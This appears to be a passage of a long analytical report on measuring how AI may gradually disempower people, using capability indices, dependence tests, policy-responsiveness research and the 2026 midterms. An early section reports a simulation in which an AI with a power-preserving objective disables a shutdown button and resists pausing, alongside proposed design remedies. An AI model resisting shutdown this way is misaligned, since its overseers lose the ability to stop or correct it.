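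The paper's long-term measure does distinguish the two cases, because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For one person at a single future date, with its parameters set to 1, the measure is −log₂ of the average of 2^(−power). The woman with one service scores 3.6 bits and the woman with twelve tools scores 3.9. The woman with one service is better off than before AI only if her access stays above 67%, rather than 58%. Raising the parameter for aversion to uncertainty to 3 raises that threshold to 89%. How reliable an AI has to be therefore depends partly on a value judgment about how much bad outcomes matter.

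The paper also suggests a remedy for AI systems that use the measure to plan. Their designers can make them assume a small chance, at every step, that they will stop working. If an AI assumes a 1% chance each month of failing for good, it has a 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, chance of still working in five years. That is below 58%, so even the simple measure would show the woman losing power by then, and the AI would have a reason to help her keep her four old abilities. Designers can also make it assume a small chance of becoming corrupted and working against people, which should discourage it from making itself indispensable.

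Without such precautions, dependence could make an AI harder to switch off. The paper finds that an AI with this objective would usually let people pause it, but less readily the more power they would lose during the pause. In one simulation, people had 100 bits of power with the AI running and 90 without it. The AI left the pause button working only if the chance that people would press it at each step was below about 1 in 11. It disabled a second button, which would have destroyed the AI, unless people were very unlikely to press that button.

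### Evidence from loss of access

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days. Participants kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. Some put tasks off until the study was over or accepted lower-quality work, and many had underestimated how long things would take. Several had come to feel that asking people for help burdened them, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the models. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more of it was their own.

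The study is useful for showing how people adjust, but it can't show how much they lost, because nobody measured their output. The 200 diary entries don't show how often participants missed the models either, since 200 was the minimum the researchers had asked for. Participants also knew in advance that they would go without the models, and one said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

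An outage comes without such warning. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Oh and colleagues cite press coverage of workers who found they couldn't do without ChatGPT. This coverage shows that some people were stuck, but not how many or for how long.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studies what happened when Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. It uses the daily output of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares the change in Italy with the change in other European countries to control for anything that affected programmers everywhere. After the ban, experienced Italian users became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced users briefly produced more and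 better code.

*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the study found no significant overall effect and suggested that ChatGPT had been holding beginners back. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasised a short-lived loss of productivity. The conclusions evidently depend a good deal on the data and methods, so the details deserve some caution.

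The ban also came only about four months after ChatGPT's release, when few programmers can have reorganised their work around it, and programmers could still use other tools. The result is probably most useful as a baseline. If a similar interruption did much more damage today, that would suggest dependence had grown.

Longer reliance seems to leave people less prepared. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, a specialised program had calculated depreciation on the firm's equipment and other fixed assets and handled the related reports. In 2015 management replaced it with a general accounting system, and accountants had to do much of this work by hand, typically in a spreadsheet. In 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April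 2017, a year or more after the change, at least some accountants still found the work burdensome and feared making mistakes.

Lenharo describes the accountants in this study as forgetting routine tasks, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the tasks as complex and write that the accountants had "lost some of their expertise". The researchers did not test anyone's skill before or after the change. In the first round of interviews, only three people mentioned the program, and only two of them worked on fixed assets. The researchers also interviewed the program's supplier, which had an interest in describing the work as difficult. Even an accountant who remembered everything would have had more work to do. The case is therefore better evidence of dependence than of how much skill the accountants had lost.

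The firm's own management withdrew the program, so a count of supplier outages would have missed the event. UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024), a summary of the team's research, reports that clients also suffered significant disruption.

### What to track

The easiest method is to ask people. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) asks software engineers to imagine arriving at work without their AI tools and describe how it would affect their day. Such answers need to be checked against what happens when the tools are actually withdrawn. The participants in the Korean study misjudged how long their work would take, and Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, also found that both workers and managers can fail to notice that skills are fading.

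Suppose a benefits office handled 150 claims a day before it had AI and handles 200 now. An auditor switches the AI off on a randomly chosen day, and the staff handle 120. The office therefore depends on AI for 80 claims a day, including 30 that it could once handle without AI. The auditor also has to check the following days, because staff may set difficult claims aside until the AI is back on.

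The drop is more serious the longer recovery takes. If the AI disappeared for good, one office might take a week to climb steadily back to 150 claims a day, and another might take a year. With an average shortfall of 15 claims a day, the first would fall 75 claims behind its old pace over 5 working days, and the second would fall 3,750 behind over 250. A one-day test would give both offices the same result, so an auditor would occasionally need to run a longer one, perhaps with only part of the staff.

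Switching cost is the total cost of moving to another supplier, including retraining, file transfers and lost clients. It limits how far a supplier can exploit its customers. If a move would cost a firm €24,000 and a rival charges the same monthly fee, the current supplier can raise its price by almost €1,000 a month and the move still wouldn't pay for itself within two years. Researchers could estimate this cost from firms that have moved, although those firms probably found it easier than most.

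The number of suppliers matters only if they fail independently. If the woman with sixteen goals had a second AI service that failed independently of the first and was also available 90% of the time, she would lose both on only 1% of days, and her power would rise to almost 4 bits. But one fault could disable both if they relied on the same model or network company. A researcher would have to find out what each service depends on, and count a model that runs on the user's own computer as a separate source.

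### Electricity and other people

Dependence isn't a loss in itself. Everyone already depends on electricity, and few people would call a household disempowered because it can't generate its own. An index that subtracted points for every kind of dependence would rank a hermit above a surgeon, which is another reason to report the security of people's abilities separately from the abilities themselves.

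People who depend on electricity have more than the goodwill of power companies to protect them. In many countries the companies have to supply households on regulated terms, a lamp works whoever sells the current, and hospitals have generators. Regulators also publish how many minutes a year the average customer spends without power. Electricity therefore shows how dependence can be made safer, and that measuring it is normal. AI needs some additional checks, because a new version of a model can change the advice that millions of people receive without any downtime.

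Dependence on other people is harder to regulate, and most of it is welcome. According to Qizilbash, Pettit accepts that people rely on one another in many ways and objects only to relationships that leave someone at another's mercy. Nussbaum regards some one-sided dependence as unavoidable, since children and many disabled people need care they can't return. But she warns that talk of someone's need for care can hide a failure to design public places they could use alone. Similarly, a company may say that customers need its AI when they really need a way to take their files elsewhere.

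Most adults' economic dependence on others has also been mutual, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will end this. No withdrawal test would detect that change, because a service can run without failure while its users lose every means of influencing whoever controls it.

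## Institutional capture: can data on individuals show it?

Suppose everyone in a country has a reliable AI agent, several suppliers compete to provide it, and nobody risks losing access. People get good medical advice at any hour and win disputes with their landlords. Meanwhile, parliament passes laws that AI systems have drafted mostly to suit a few large firms, and neither protests nor elections change much. Each person can do more in private life, but citizens together have lost the power to change laws, firms or public services. This is institutional capture, in which institutions come to serve interests other than those of the people they exist to serve.

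Institutional capture is the hardest case for a capability index, because an index built from data on individuals could rise while the capture happens. One such measure adds up a person's squared chances of attaining her goals and takes the logarithm. Suppose a typical citizen has twenty private goals, and her chance of attaining each rises from 0.6 to 0.9. She also wants five changes in the law, and her chance of getting each one if she campaigns for it falls from 0.3 to 0.03. Her measured power rises from 2.9 bits to 4.0. If her political chances had stayed at 0.3, it would be only 0.04 bits higher.

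Scoring politics separately would stop the private gains from hiding the loss. But researchers would still need to detect the drop from 0.3 to 0.03, which they can't do by testing her skills or checking her income.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states came to serve their citizens largely because they needed them. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. AI could weaken those reasons in stages:

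1. A state that lives on taxes from people's work gains when its citizens are educated, healthy and employed.
2. AI takes over much of that work, and the state collects more of its revenue from AI profits.
3. The state now gains less from investing in people, and loses less if they are unhappy or unproductive.
4. AI also replaces police officers, soldiers and officials, who could have refused an order or applied a harsh rule leniently. Better surveillance lets the state stop protests before they grow.
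5. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Voters can replace the politicians without changing much.

Governments would adopt AI because they compete with one another, and because software costs less than officials and doesn't take bribes.

The third step is probably the weakest. Pensioners pay little tax on work and don't serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people who have little economic leverage. But pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else, and no democracy has yet tested whether votes would be enough if hardly anyone worked.

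Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread a loss of human influence from one to the others, though one might also expect the three to keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. An AI company could use its profits to lobby for looser rules and to advertise machine decisions as normal. Fewer voters would then object to the looser rules, and those rules would raise the company's profits.

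Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If a government regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains influence over what voters believe. If voters get more direct power over the government, AI-made culture that misleads them can do more political harm. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to also track these connections, including how much AI takes part in lobbying.

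### Do groups have capabilities?

Capability theorists can treat institutions as social conversion factors. A tenant can do less with her legal rights if the court takes five years than if it takes a month. On this approach, only individuals have capabilities, and institutions matter because they make those capabilities larger or smaller.

Other theorists think some capabilities belong to groups. The sociologist Peter Evans argued in 2002 that people need unions, parties and village councils to pursue the lives they value, and often to work out what they value. Solava Ibrahim, who studied self-help groups in Egypt, used the term "collective capabilities" for what people can achieve only by acting together. Sen replied to Evans that most such abilities belong to individuals, though they depend on other people, because the benefits occur in individual lives.

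In a hypothetical city of 100,000 residents, any 3,000 can force a referendum by signing a petition, until the council abolishes this right. Each resident individually loses almost nothing, as when a million voters give up the vote, so adding up individual losses would miss the change.

Sen's side can still describe the loss in individual terms. Each resident could once force a referendum together with 2,999 willing others, and now she can't. This description seems right, and it avoids treating the city as a being with its own welfare. But a researcher would never find that ability in data on residents' skills or incomes, and would have to read the city's rules and check whether the council obeys them. Collective capabilities may therefore reduce to individual ones in theory, but measuring them requires data on institutions.

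Counting decisive coalitions would reveal whether a right had been abolished. It would be less useful for judging whether a government that keeps all the formal rights still responds to people.

### Does policy follow public opinion?

Political scientists study this by comparing polls with what governments later do:

policy = α + β × public support

Here β is responsiveness, or how much more likely a change becomes as more people support it, and α is how likely changes are regardless of support. In a captured state, β should be close to zero, even if its citizens are healthy and skilled.

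Martin Gilens collected polls on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether each change happened within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page concluded from these data that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy. If so, ordinary Americans had lost most of their say long before generative AI.

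Bashir (2015) argued that the evidence was weaker than this suggests, and Gilens and Page disputed the simulation he relied on. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were better at blocking changes than at getting them. Only 37% of the changes that the affluent alone favoured went through, compared with 26% of those that the middle-income group alone favoured.

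Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identified a deeper problem. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Invented figures show how this can mislead:

| Who supports the change more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
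| The affluent | 30% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 40% |

Whichever group is keener on a policy, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But if a researcher ignores which group is keener, the average chance is 40% at every level of support among the poor, so they seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups and applied Gilens's method to the results. The method estimated responsiveness at −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data.

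This doesn't prove that American governments listen to the poor. Different groups' opinions are so similar (the correlation between the middle and the affluent is 0.94) that, even with a corrected method, the poor would appear to have influence even if the government ignored them. Enns concludes that the data can only show responsiveness to the public as a whole, which was at least as strong as responsiveness to business groups.

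The data also don't measure the influence of billionaires. The 90th percentile corresponds to a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asks Enns whether the rich rule anyway. Enns agrees that influence differs a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top, but thinks nobody can establish this from Gilens's data.

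A high β can also be due to luck. Replying to a criticism by Enns, Gilens (2015) argued in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want only because elites want them too. In a captured state, people could do well this way for years and discover they had no influence only when their interests diverged from those of the AI companies. If AI-made media also persuaded people to want what the government already planned, policy and opinion would match better as the capture got worse.

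The measure is also slow. Gilens's data cover about 80 policies a year. With similar new data, researchers would need about eight years of policies to distinguish a halving of responsiveness to the public from chance, and another four years to see which of the last of those policies became law. Even then, they couldn't attribute the fall to AI without comparing, for example, states or policy areas where governments had adopted it at different times.

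### Expert ratings

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes new figures every year. It asks several experts on each country detailed questions about its institutions, and adjusts for differences in how strictly they score. Some of the questions are close to what a researcher would need. These cover whether policymakers routinely consult civil society organisations, how far political power depends on wealth, whether laws are clear and predictable, and how often the government obeys court rulings it disagrees with.

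A steep fall in these ratings would be good evidence that citizens had lost influence, even if surveys showed them thriving in private life. Experts are likely to notice a cancelled election or a minister who defies a court, but they may miss a minister who consults the unions as usual and then does whatever an AI model recommends. Experts also read much the same news, so if they all became gloomy about AI, the ratings could fall without any change in the institutions.

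The ratings alone can't show whether AI caused a change. A researcher could combine them with records of when each government started using AI, but governments that are already becoming less accountable may be more eager to adopt it.

### Appeals against official decisions

Appeals show whether people can get a public body to correct its mistakes. Agencies often record how many appeals succeed and how long they take, but AI can distort both figures. Suppose a tribunal hears 1,000 benefits appeals a year and upholds half. Then AI agents make appeals easy to write, and 3,000 people appeal, 900 of them with good cases. The tribunal can still hear only 1,000, chosen at random, so about 300 people win instead of 500, and 2,000 are still waiting at the end of the year.

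Everyone has become better at appealing, but fewer people get their money. The success rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, even though the tribunal is as fair as before. Auditors could avoid this confusion by checking a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed, and recording what share of the wrong ones the office corrects within six months. If the office introduces AI in some regions before others, comparing them could show what the AI changed. Of all these measures, the share of wrong decisions corrected is the easiest to link to AI.

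But people can win appeals without changing the rule that harmed them. In the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to average people's yearly income, and the government demanded welfare payments back from those who seemed to have earned too much. Tribunal members found in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings, but it kept demanding money from other people until 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI, but an AI system could apply a bad rule just as widely.

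A record of appeals would have shown citizens winning against the state, but a researcher also has to find out how many times an office must lose before it changes its practice. Public consultations allow a similar test. If an agency uses AI to sort comments on proposed rules, an auditor could submit comments that point out real mistakes and see whether any official reads them and corrects the draft.

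### States that live on oil

No government gets most of its revenue from AI profits yet, but several have relied on oil for decades and so need their citizens' taxes less. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an example of what AI might do to governments. Some also resemble the hard case at the start of this section. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is in the highest group on the Human Development Index, although its people can't vote its rulers out of office.

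*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) concludes instead that dependence on oil and minerals does not undermine democracy.

They disagree partly over method. A country with weak institutions might stay authoritarian and also fail to develop any industry besides oil. Oil and dictatorship would then occur together without either causing the other. The published version of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) warns that comparisons between countries can be misleading for this reason. Haber and Menaldo instead looked at whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil, using data going back to 1800, and found no such tendency.

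Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign-owned firms took much of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of them. This shift is the most convincing explanation because it accounts for both sets of results, but it deserves some caution, since researchers who already know the data can often find a date that divides them neatly.

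If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI profits depends on who receives them. A government that taxed the profits heavily could become independent of its citizens, as governments funded by oil did. If companies kept most of the profits, citizens would have more reason to worry about the companies' influence over the government.

The comparison with oil states may overstate the risk from AI, because most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that survive, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that democracies will decay. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. The comparison may also understate the risk, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and a state with advanced AI might not.

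### AI companies and the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors have already tried to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US campaign group that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

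The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of American voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI super PACs changed tactics in response to hostility from both parties' voters. According to Sledge's figures, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI and who lost. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

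The industry did badly in the November midterms. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favour AI safety rules won widely. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together. The side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and they had spent $74.7 million on the losers in those races and $28.3 million on the winners. White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) notes that the groups could still claim many victories because they had also backed candidates in safe seats.

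These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies have already captured American elections, but not strong evidence. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of what voters thought of AI. Hashim also judges that AI did not decide most people's votes.

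Local votes on data centres are more telling because they were about a single issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centres also helped shape some key races. According to Hashim, more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres passed, and he now expects Congress to pass stronger AI laws too. Jedlička finds this sort of organised resistance missing from gradual disempowerment scenarios. It is also a collective capability in use, since no single voter could have stopped a data centre.

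Companies have other ways to influence policy, and elections reveal little about them. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 focused on overriding state rules, although state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills the year before. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes a federal order on AI as a challenge to the will of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. Neither fact proves that companies got their way, because an administration may oppose state rules for its own reasons. Voters in 2026 also still had their jobs and paid most of the taxes, so their success doesn't show what they could do without that leverage.

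State AI bills may be the best way to measure AI companies' influence as it changes. Researchers could record what the companies wanted from each bill, poll residents on the same question, and count how often each side got its way when they disagreed. Fifty states produce far more cases than Congress does, and the states would differ in how much they rely on AI. The main difficulty would be bills that companies kept off the agenda, so researchers would also have to ask residents which laws they wanted that no one had proposed.

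## Building a capability index for AI and testing it against the alternatives

A record of state bills can show whether voters still get their way, but not whether they can understand a contract or cope when a chatbot is down. To combine such abilities in one figure, a statistician has to choose what to measure, where to set the cutoffs, how much weight to give each failure and which year to use as the baseline. An invented town of ten people can show how much these choices affect the result.

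### Five indicators and a starting year

Alkire notes that an indicator should be accurate, respond to change over time and not duplicate another indicator, and that researchers must be able to collect data for it. The town's statistician chooses five indicators and gives each a weight of one fifth.

| Indicator | A person fails if | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aided ability | She completes fewer than 6 of 10 everyday tasks with her usual AI | Test |
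| Unaided ability | She completes fewer than 4 of 10 similar tasks without AI | Test |
| Secure access | One company or official could cut off a service she needs, and replacing it would take over a month | Interview and contracts |
| Effective appeal | The office she deals with corrects fewer than half of its wrong decisions within six months | Audit of the office |
| Self-direction | She accepts most recommendations that conflict with priorities she stated a week earlier | Test with planted recommendations |

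The statistician uses tests where she can, because self-reports can mislead.

Choosing a starting year is difficult because AI is already in wide use. For literacy and numeracy, the OECD's adult skills survey has figures from around the time of ChatGPT's release, but nothing comparable exists for the other indicators. If the town starts in 2027 and defines failure as a fall from each person's 2027 score, the index will miss anything people lost earlier. Fixed cutoffs avoid this problem. The tasks will still go out of date, so the statistician could revise them every five years and run the old and new lists side by side for a year, as price statisticians do when they update a shopping basket.

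### Ten people

A person counts as disempowered if she fails at least two of the five indicators, or 40% of the total weight. Persons 2, 3 and 4 all deal with the same badly run benefits office.

| Person | Fails | Number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaided ability, secure access | 2 |
| 2 | Unaided ability, secure access, effective appeal | 3 |
| 3 | Unaided ability, effective appeal, self-direction | 3 |
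| 4 | Aided ability, unaided ability, secure access, effective appeal | 4 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | Unaided ability | 1 each |
| 8 | Secure access | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | Nothing | 0 |

Four in ten people count as disempowered, so *H* is 0.4. They fail three in five indicators on average, so *A* is 0.6, and the index is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Suppose the town council argues that nobody needs to work without AI any more, and has the unaided ability indicator removed from the index. Each of the other four indicators then has a weight of 25%. Person 1 fails only one, so her score of 25% is below the 40% cutoff and she no longer counts as disempowered. The other three people fail two, two and three indicators. *H* is 0.3 and *A* is about 0.58, which gives an index of 0.175. The town looks 27% less disempowered, although nobody's life has changed.

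Other choices matter even more:

| Choice | Share of people who count | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal weights, 40% cutoff | 40% | 0.24 |
| Unaided ability left out | 30% | 0.175 |
| Aided ability left out | 40% | 0.275 |
| Half of the total weight on unaided ability | 70% | 0.45 |
| Any one failure is enough | 80% | 0.32 |
| Only people who fail all five count | 0% | 0 |

Real data show the same pattern. In *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, Alkire (2011) calculates that the 2010 Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) would have classed an average of 58% of people in 104 countries as poor if it had required only one deprivation, and 0% if it had required all ten.

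The choice of weights can affect whether the index shows improvement, as well as its level. Suppose that a year later the benefits office has started correcting its mistakes, so persons 2, 3 and 4 pass on effective appeal, but persons 8 and 9 have lost their unaided ability. With equal weights, the index falls from 0.24 to 0.22, an improvement, even though the share of people who count as disempowered rises from 40% to 50%. If unaided ability has half the weight, the index instead gets worse, rising from 0.45 to 0.525. The town appears to be doing better if unaided ability has less than one third of the weight and worse if it has more, with the remaining weight divided equally.

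### The case against a single number

Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, objected on similar grounds when the MPI came out, saying that it added up unlike things without knowing their relative price (Ravallion 2010, *Guest Blog*). Economists can use market prices as weights when they add up a household's spending, but a right of appeal has no market price.

In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) extended the criticism to every index whose makers can choose the components and weights more or less freely. These choices imply trade-offs that few users notice. The MPI gives the death of a child the same weight as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning hardly any household goods combined. By Ravallion's calculation, the 2010 Human Development Index implicitly valued an extra year of life at about $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest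 countries. The town's index has such trade-offs too, since it stays at exactly 0.24 if person 2 gains secure access and person 4 loses self-direction.

Ravallion also found the usual robustness tests too weak. The makers of an index often recalculate it with other weights and report that the two versions are highly correlated. But the World Bank's ranking of how easy it is to do business had a correlation of 0.98 with another version in which one country fell from about 50th place to 80th. He saw a "dashboard", which reports each component separately, as the natural alternative to a single index.

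Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, replied that the weights were open value judgments, which critics could change and test. She cited Sen, who considered it an advantage that explicit weights invite public argument. She also noted that readers can break the index down to see how people are poor. In the town, unaided ability accounts for 4 of the 12 failures among the people counted, secure access and effective appeal for 3 each, and the other two for 1 each.

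Her best argument is that a dashboard doesn't show how problems overlap. It might show that 30% of people are malnourished and 30% of children are out of school, but not whether these problems affect the same families. Overlap matters a great deal with AI. Suppose two towns of 100 people have identical dashboards, with 50 people failing unaided ability and 50 failing secure access. In the first town they are the same 50 people, so half the town is stranded if the AI company shuts down. In the second they are different people, so everyone who loses the service can manage without it.

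To see the overlap, researchers have to collect all the data from the same people. Ravallion considers this a serious drawback because better data on each component often exist in separate surveys, but it seems worth accepting here. Once researchers have those data, they can publish the percentage of people who fail both indicators without choosing any weights. So Alkire's argument supports joint data more strongly than it supports a composite index.

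A statistician who publishes an index should report the turning point next to it. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, observe that earlier robustness tests gave too little guidance on which alternative weights to try, and propose a way to choose them. For the town, one could ask residents how much weight they would give unaided ability. If nearly all of them answer between 10% and 30%, the town has improved by the standards of nearly all of them. If their answers run up to 50%, they disagree about what improvement means.

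### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

No published index yet combines these five indicators, but several recent projects have tried to build something related.

AI Matrix's *Methodology* describes a website that scores countries on "access" and "agency", using public data on how people use Claude. Access is the logarithm of conversations per person. Agency is the average of up to four components: how often people work with Claude step by step or use it to learn, how rarely they just give it orders, how often tasks succeed, and how educated the prompts seem. AI Matrix calls the combination of high access and low agency "passive dependency", and puts Colombia, Panama and several Gulf states in that group.

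This is a clever use of existing data, but it would be poor at detecting gradual disempowerment because the site rescales each component so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The scores could therefore miss a loss that every country shared. If three countries have step-by-step rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, they score 0, 0.5 and 1. If all three rates then fall by 20 percentage points, the scores stay the same.

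The number of components also changes between releases, from two to four and then to three. The site puts any country where coursework makes up more than 30% of use in its "full dependency" stage, whatever its agency score. That may be why India is in the group with low agency even though the site reports strong collaboration rates for its users.

Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, takes a different approach with the Effective Cognitive Population, which adjusts a country's population for skills and for readiness to use AI:

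ECP = *N* × *H* × (1 + *A* × *C*)

*N* is the population and *H* is expected lifetime productivity as a fraction of its full potential, based on the World Bank's data on health, learning and work. (*H* and *A* had different meanings in the town's index.) *A* and *C* are scores from 0 to 1, *A* for digital infrastructure and innovation and *C* for regulation and ethics. With *H* = 0.5, *A* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.5, a million people count as 650,000, compared with 500,000 if AI is ignored.

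In the formula, AI readiness can raise a country's score but never lower it. If AI weakened people's skills, the loss could appear only later, through *H*. Shin intends the measure for planning a country's productive capacity, though, and his tests are a better model for a disempowerment index than his formula. Across 144 countries, he compares the measure with a simpler one that uses only population and human capital. Adding the AI terms raises the share of variation in economic output that the measure accounts for from 84.9% to 88.2%, and reduces the error when he predicts each country from all the others. He also tries 27 alternative rules and reports that the data do not support a real interaction between *A* and *C*.

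The Human Capability Metric in *Beyond Outcomes* is the closest in spirit to such an index, because one of its four parts is agency. Researchers would start with a profile of unweighted indicators, drawn from sources such as V-Dem's expert ratings, the World Values Survey and literacy statistics, and add weights only after estimating them. Combining the parts into one number is optional. Starting with an unweighted profile seems right, but the metric isn't designed to detect the effects of AI.

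Other projects cover a single field or assess something other than individual people. *CARE* (2026) applies the capability approach to AI tools for reproductive health, and treats a tool's design as a conversion factor that helps explain why people with equal access end up with unequal capabilities. *Expanding AI sovereignty to AI agency*, by Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page, offers leaders a repeatable way to assess AI maturity, sovereignty and agency. A country could do well on such an assessment while its citizens had no say in how the government used AI.

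### Four kinds of metric compared

A capability index would also have to compete with the other three kinds of metric. The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Kind of metric | Warning time | Data available now | Resistance to gaming | Tracing a change to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Early for lost bargaining power, none for income that others can withdraw | Good: official monthly and quarterly series | High | Hard: trade, recessions and weaker unions affect the same figures |
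| Control over decisions | Early when AI gets a formal role, late for rubber-stamping | Poor: few records of which decisions AI makes | Low: an institution can keep people in seats that no longer matter | Fairly easy if records show when AI arrived |
| Capabilities | Early for fading skills and insecure access, late for captured institutions | Partial: official skill tests about once a decade | Medium: people can practise for a test | Fairly easy if researchers test people with and without AI |
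| Judging and acting for oneself | Early for individuals, unclear for society | Plentiful, but AI companies hold much of it | Low: the company under scrutiny supplies the conversations | Easy to see what the AI did, hard to know what the person would have done without it |

Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. Examiners could draw the ten everyday tasks at random from a large secret pool, which would make them hard to practise for. Records of control would improve if standards bodies asked for them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that an organisation such as NIST, the US standards agency, could treat the make-up of decisive coalitions as a dimension of AI risk alongside reliability and security. Labour's share of income would be harder to fix as a measure, because it responds to more than AI.

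### Three invented countries

The differences are easier to see in extreme cases. Each of these countries has 100 people.

People in the first society are rich but powerless. The state pays every household €90,000 a year out of AI profits, and several companies compete to supply excellent AI, but elections change nothing and officials ignore complaints.

The second is poor but self-governing. Households live on €3,000 a year and few people can afford AI, but citizens' assemblies dismiss bad officials and public offices correct their mistakes.

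In the third, households earn €40,000, and people manage their work, health and legal affairs very well, but only while one company's model keeps running. No one could replace that model within a month.

| | Rich but powerless | Poor but self-governing | Capable while the service runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | €90,000 | €3,000 | €40,000 |
| Who can settle public decisions | Officials and their AI systems | Citizens | Citizens, as long as the company keeps the service on |
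| Fail aided ability | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Fail unaided ability | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Fail secure access | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fail effective appeal | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail self-direction | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Index | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

(Everyone who fails self-direction also fails unaided ability, and so do 40 of the 60 people in the poor country who fail aided ability.)

Ranking the countries by income puts the rich country first and doesn't show what is wrong with it. The poor country comes first on a measure of control, although most people there can't do everyday tasks that are easy elsewhere. All three countries score almost the same on self-direction. The index works well for the third country, where it shows a danger that neither income nor aided ability would reveal.

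The index does badly on the other two countries. It gives them almost the same score for completely different reasons, and it ranks the rich country, where nobody can get an official to correct a mistake, as the least disempowered of the three. Everyone there has lost effective appeal, but 70 people have lost nothing else and so fall below the cutoff. Changing the weights doesn't settle the matter. If effective appeal had 40% of the weight and the other indicators 15% each, the rich country would go from the best score to the worst, at 0.46, while the third country's score would fall to 0.045 and the poor country's would be zero.

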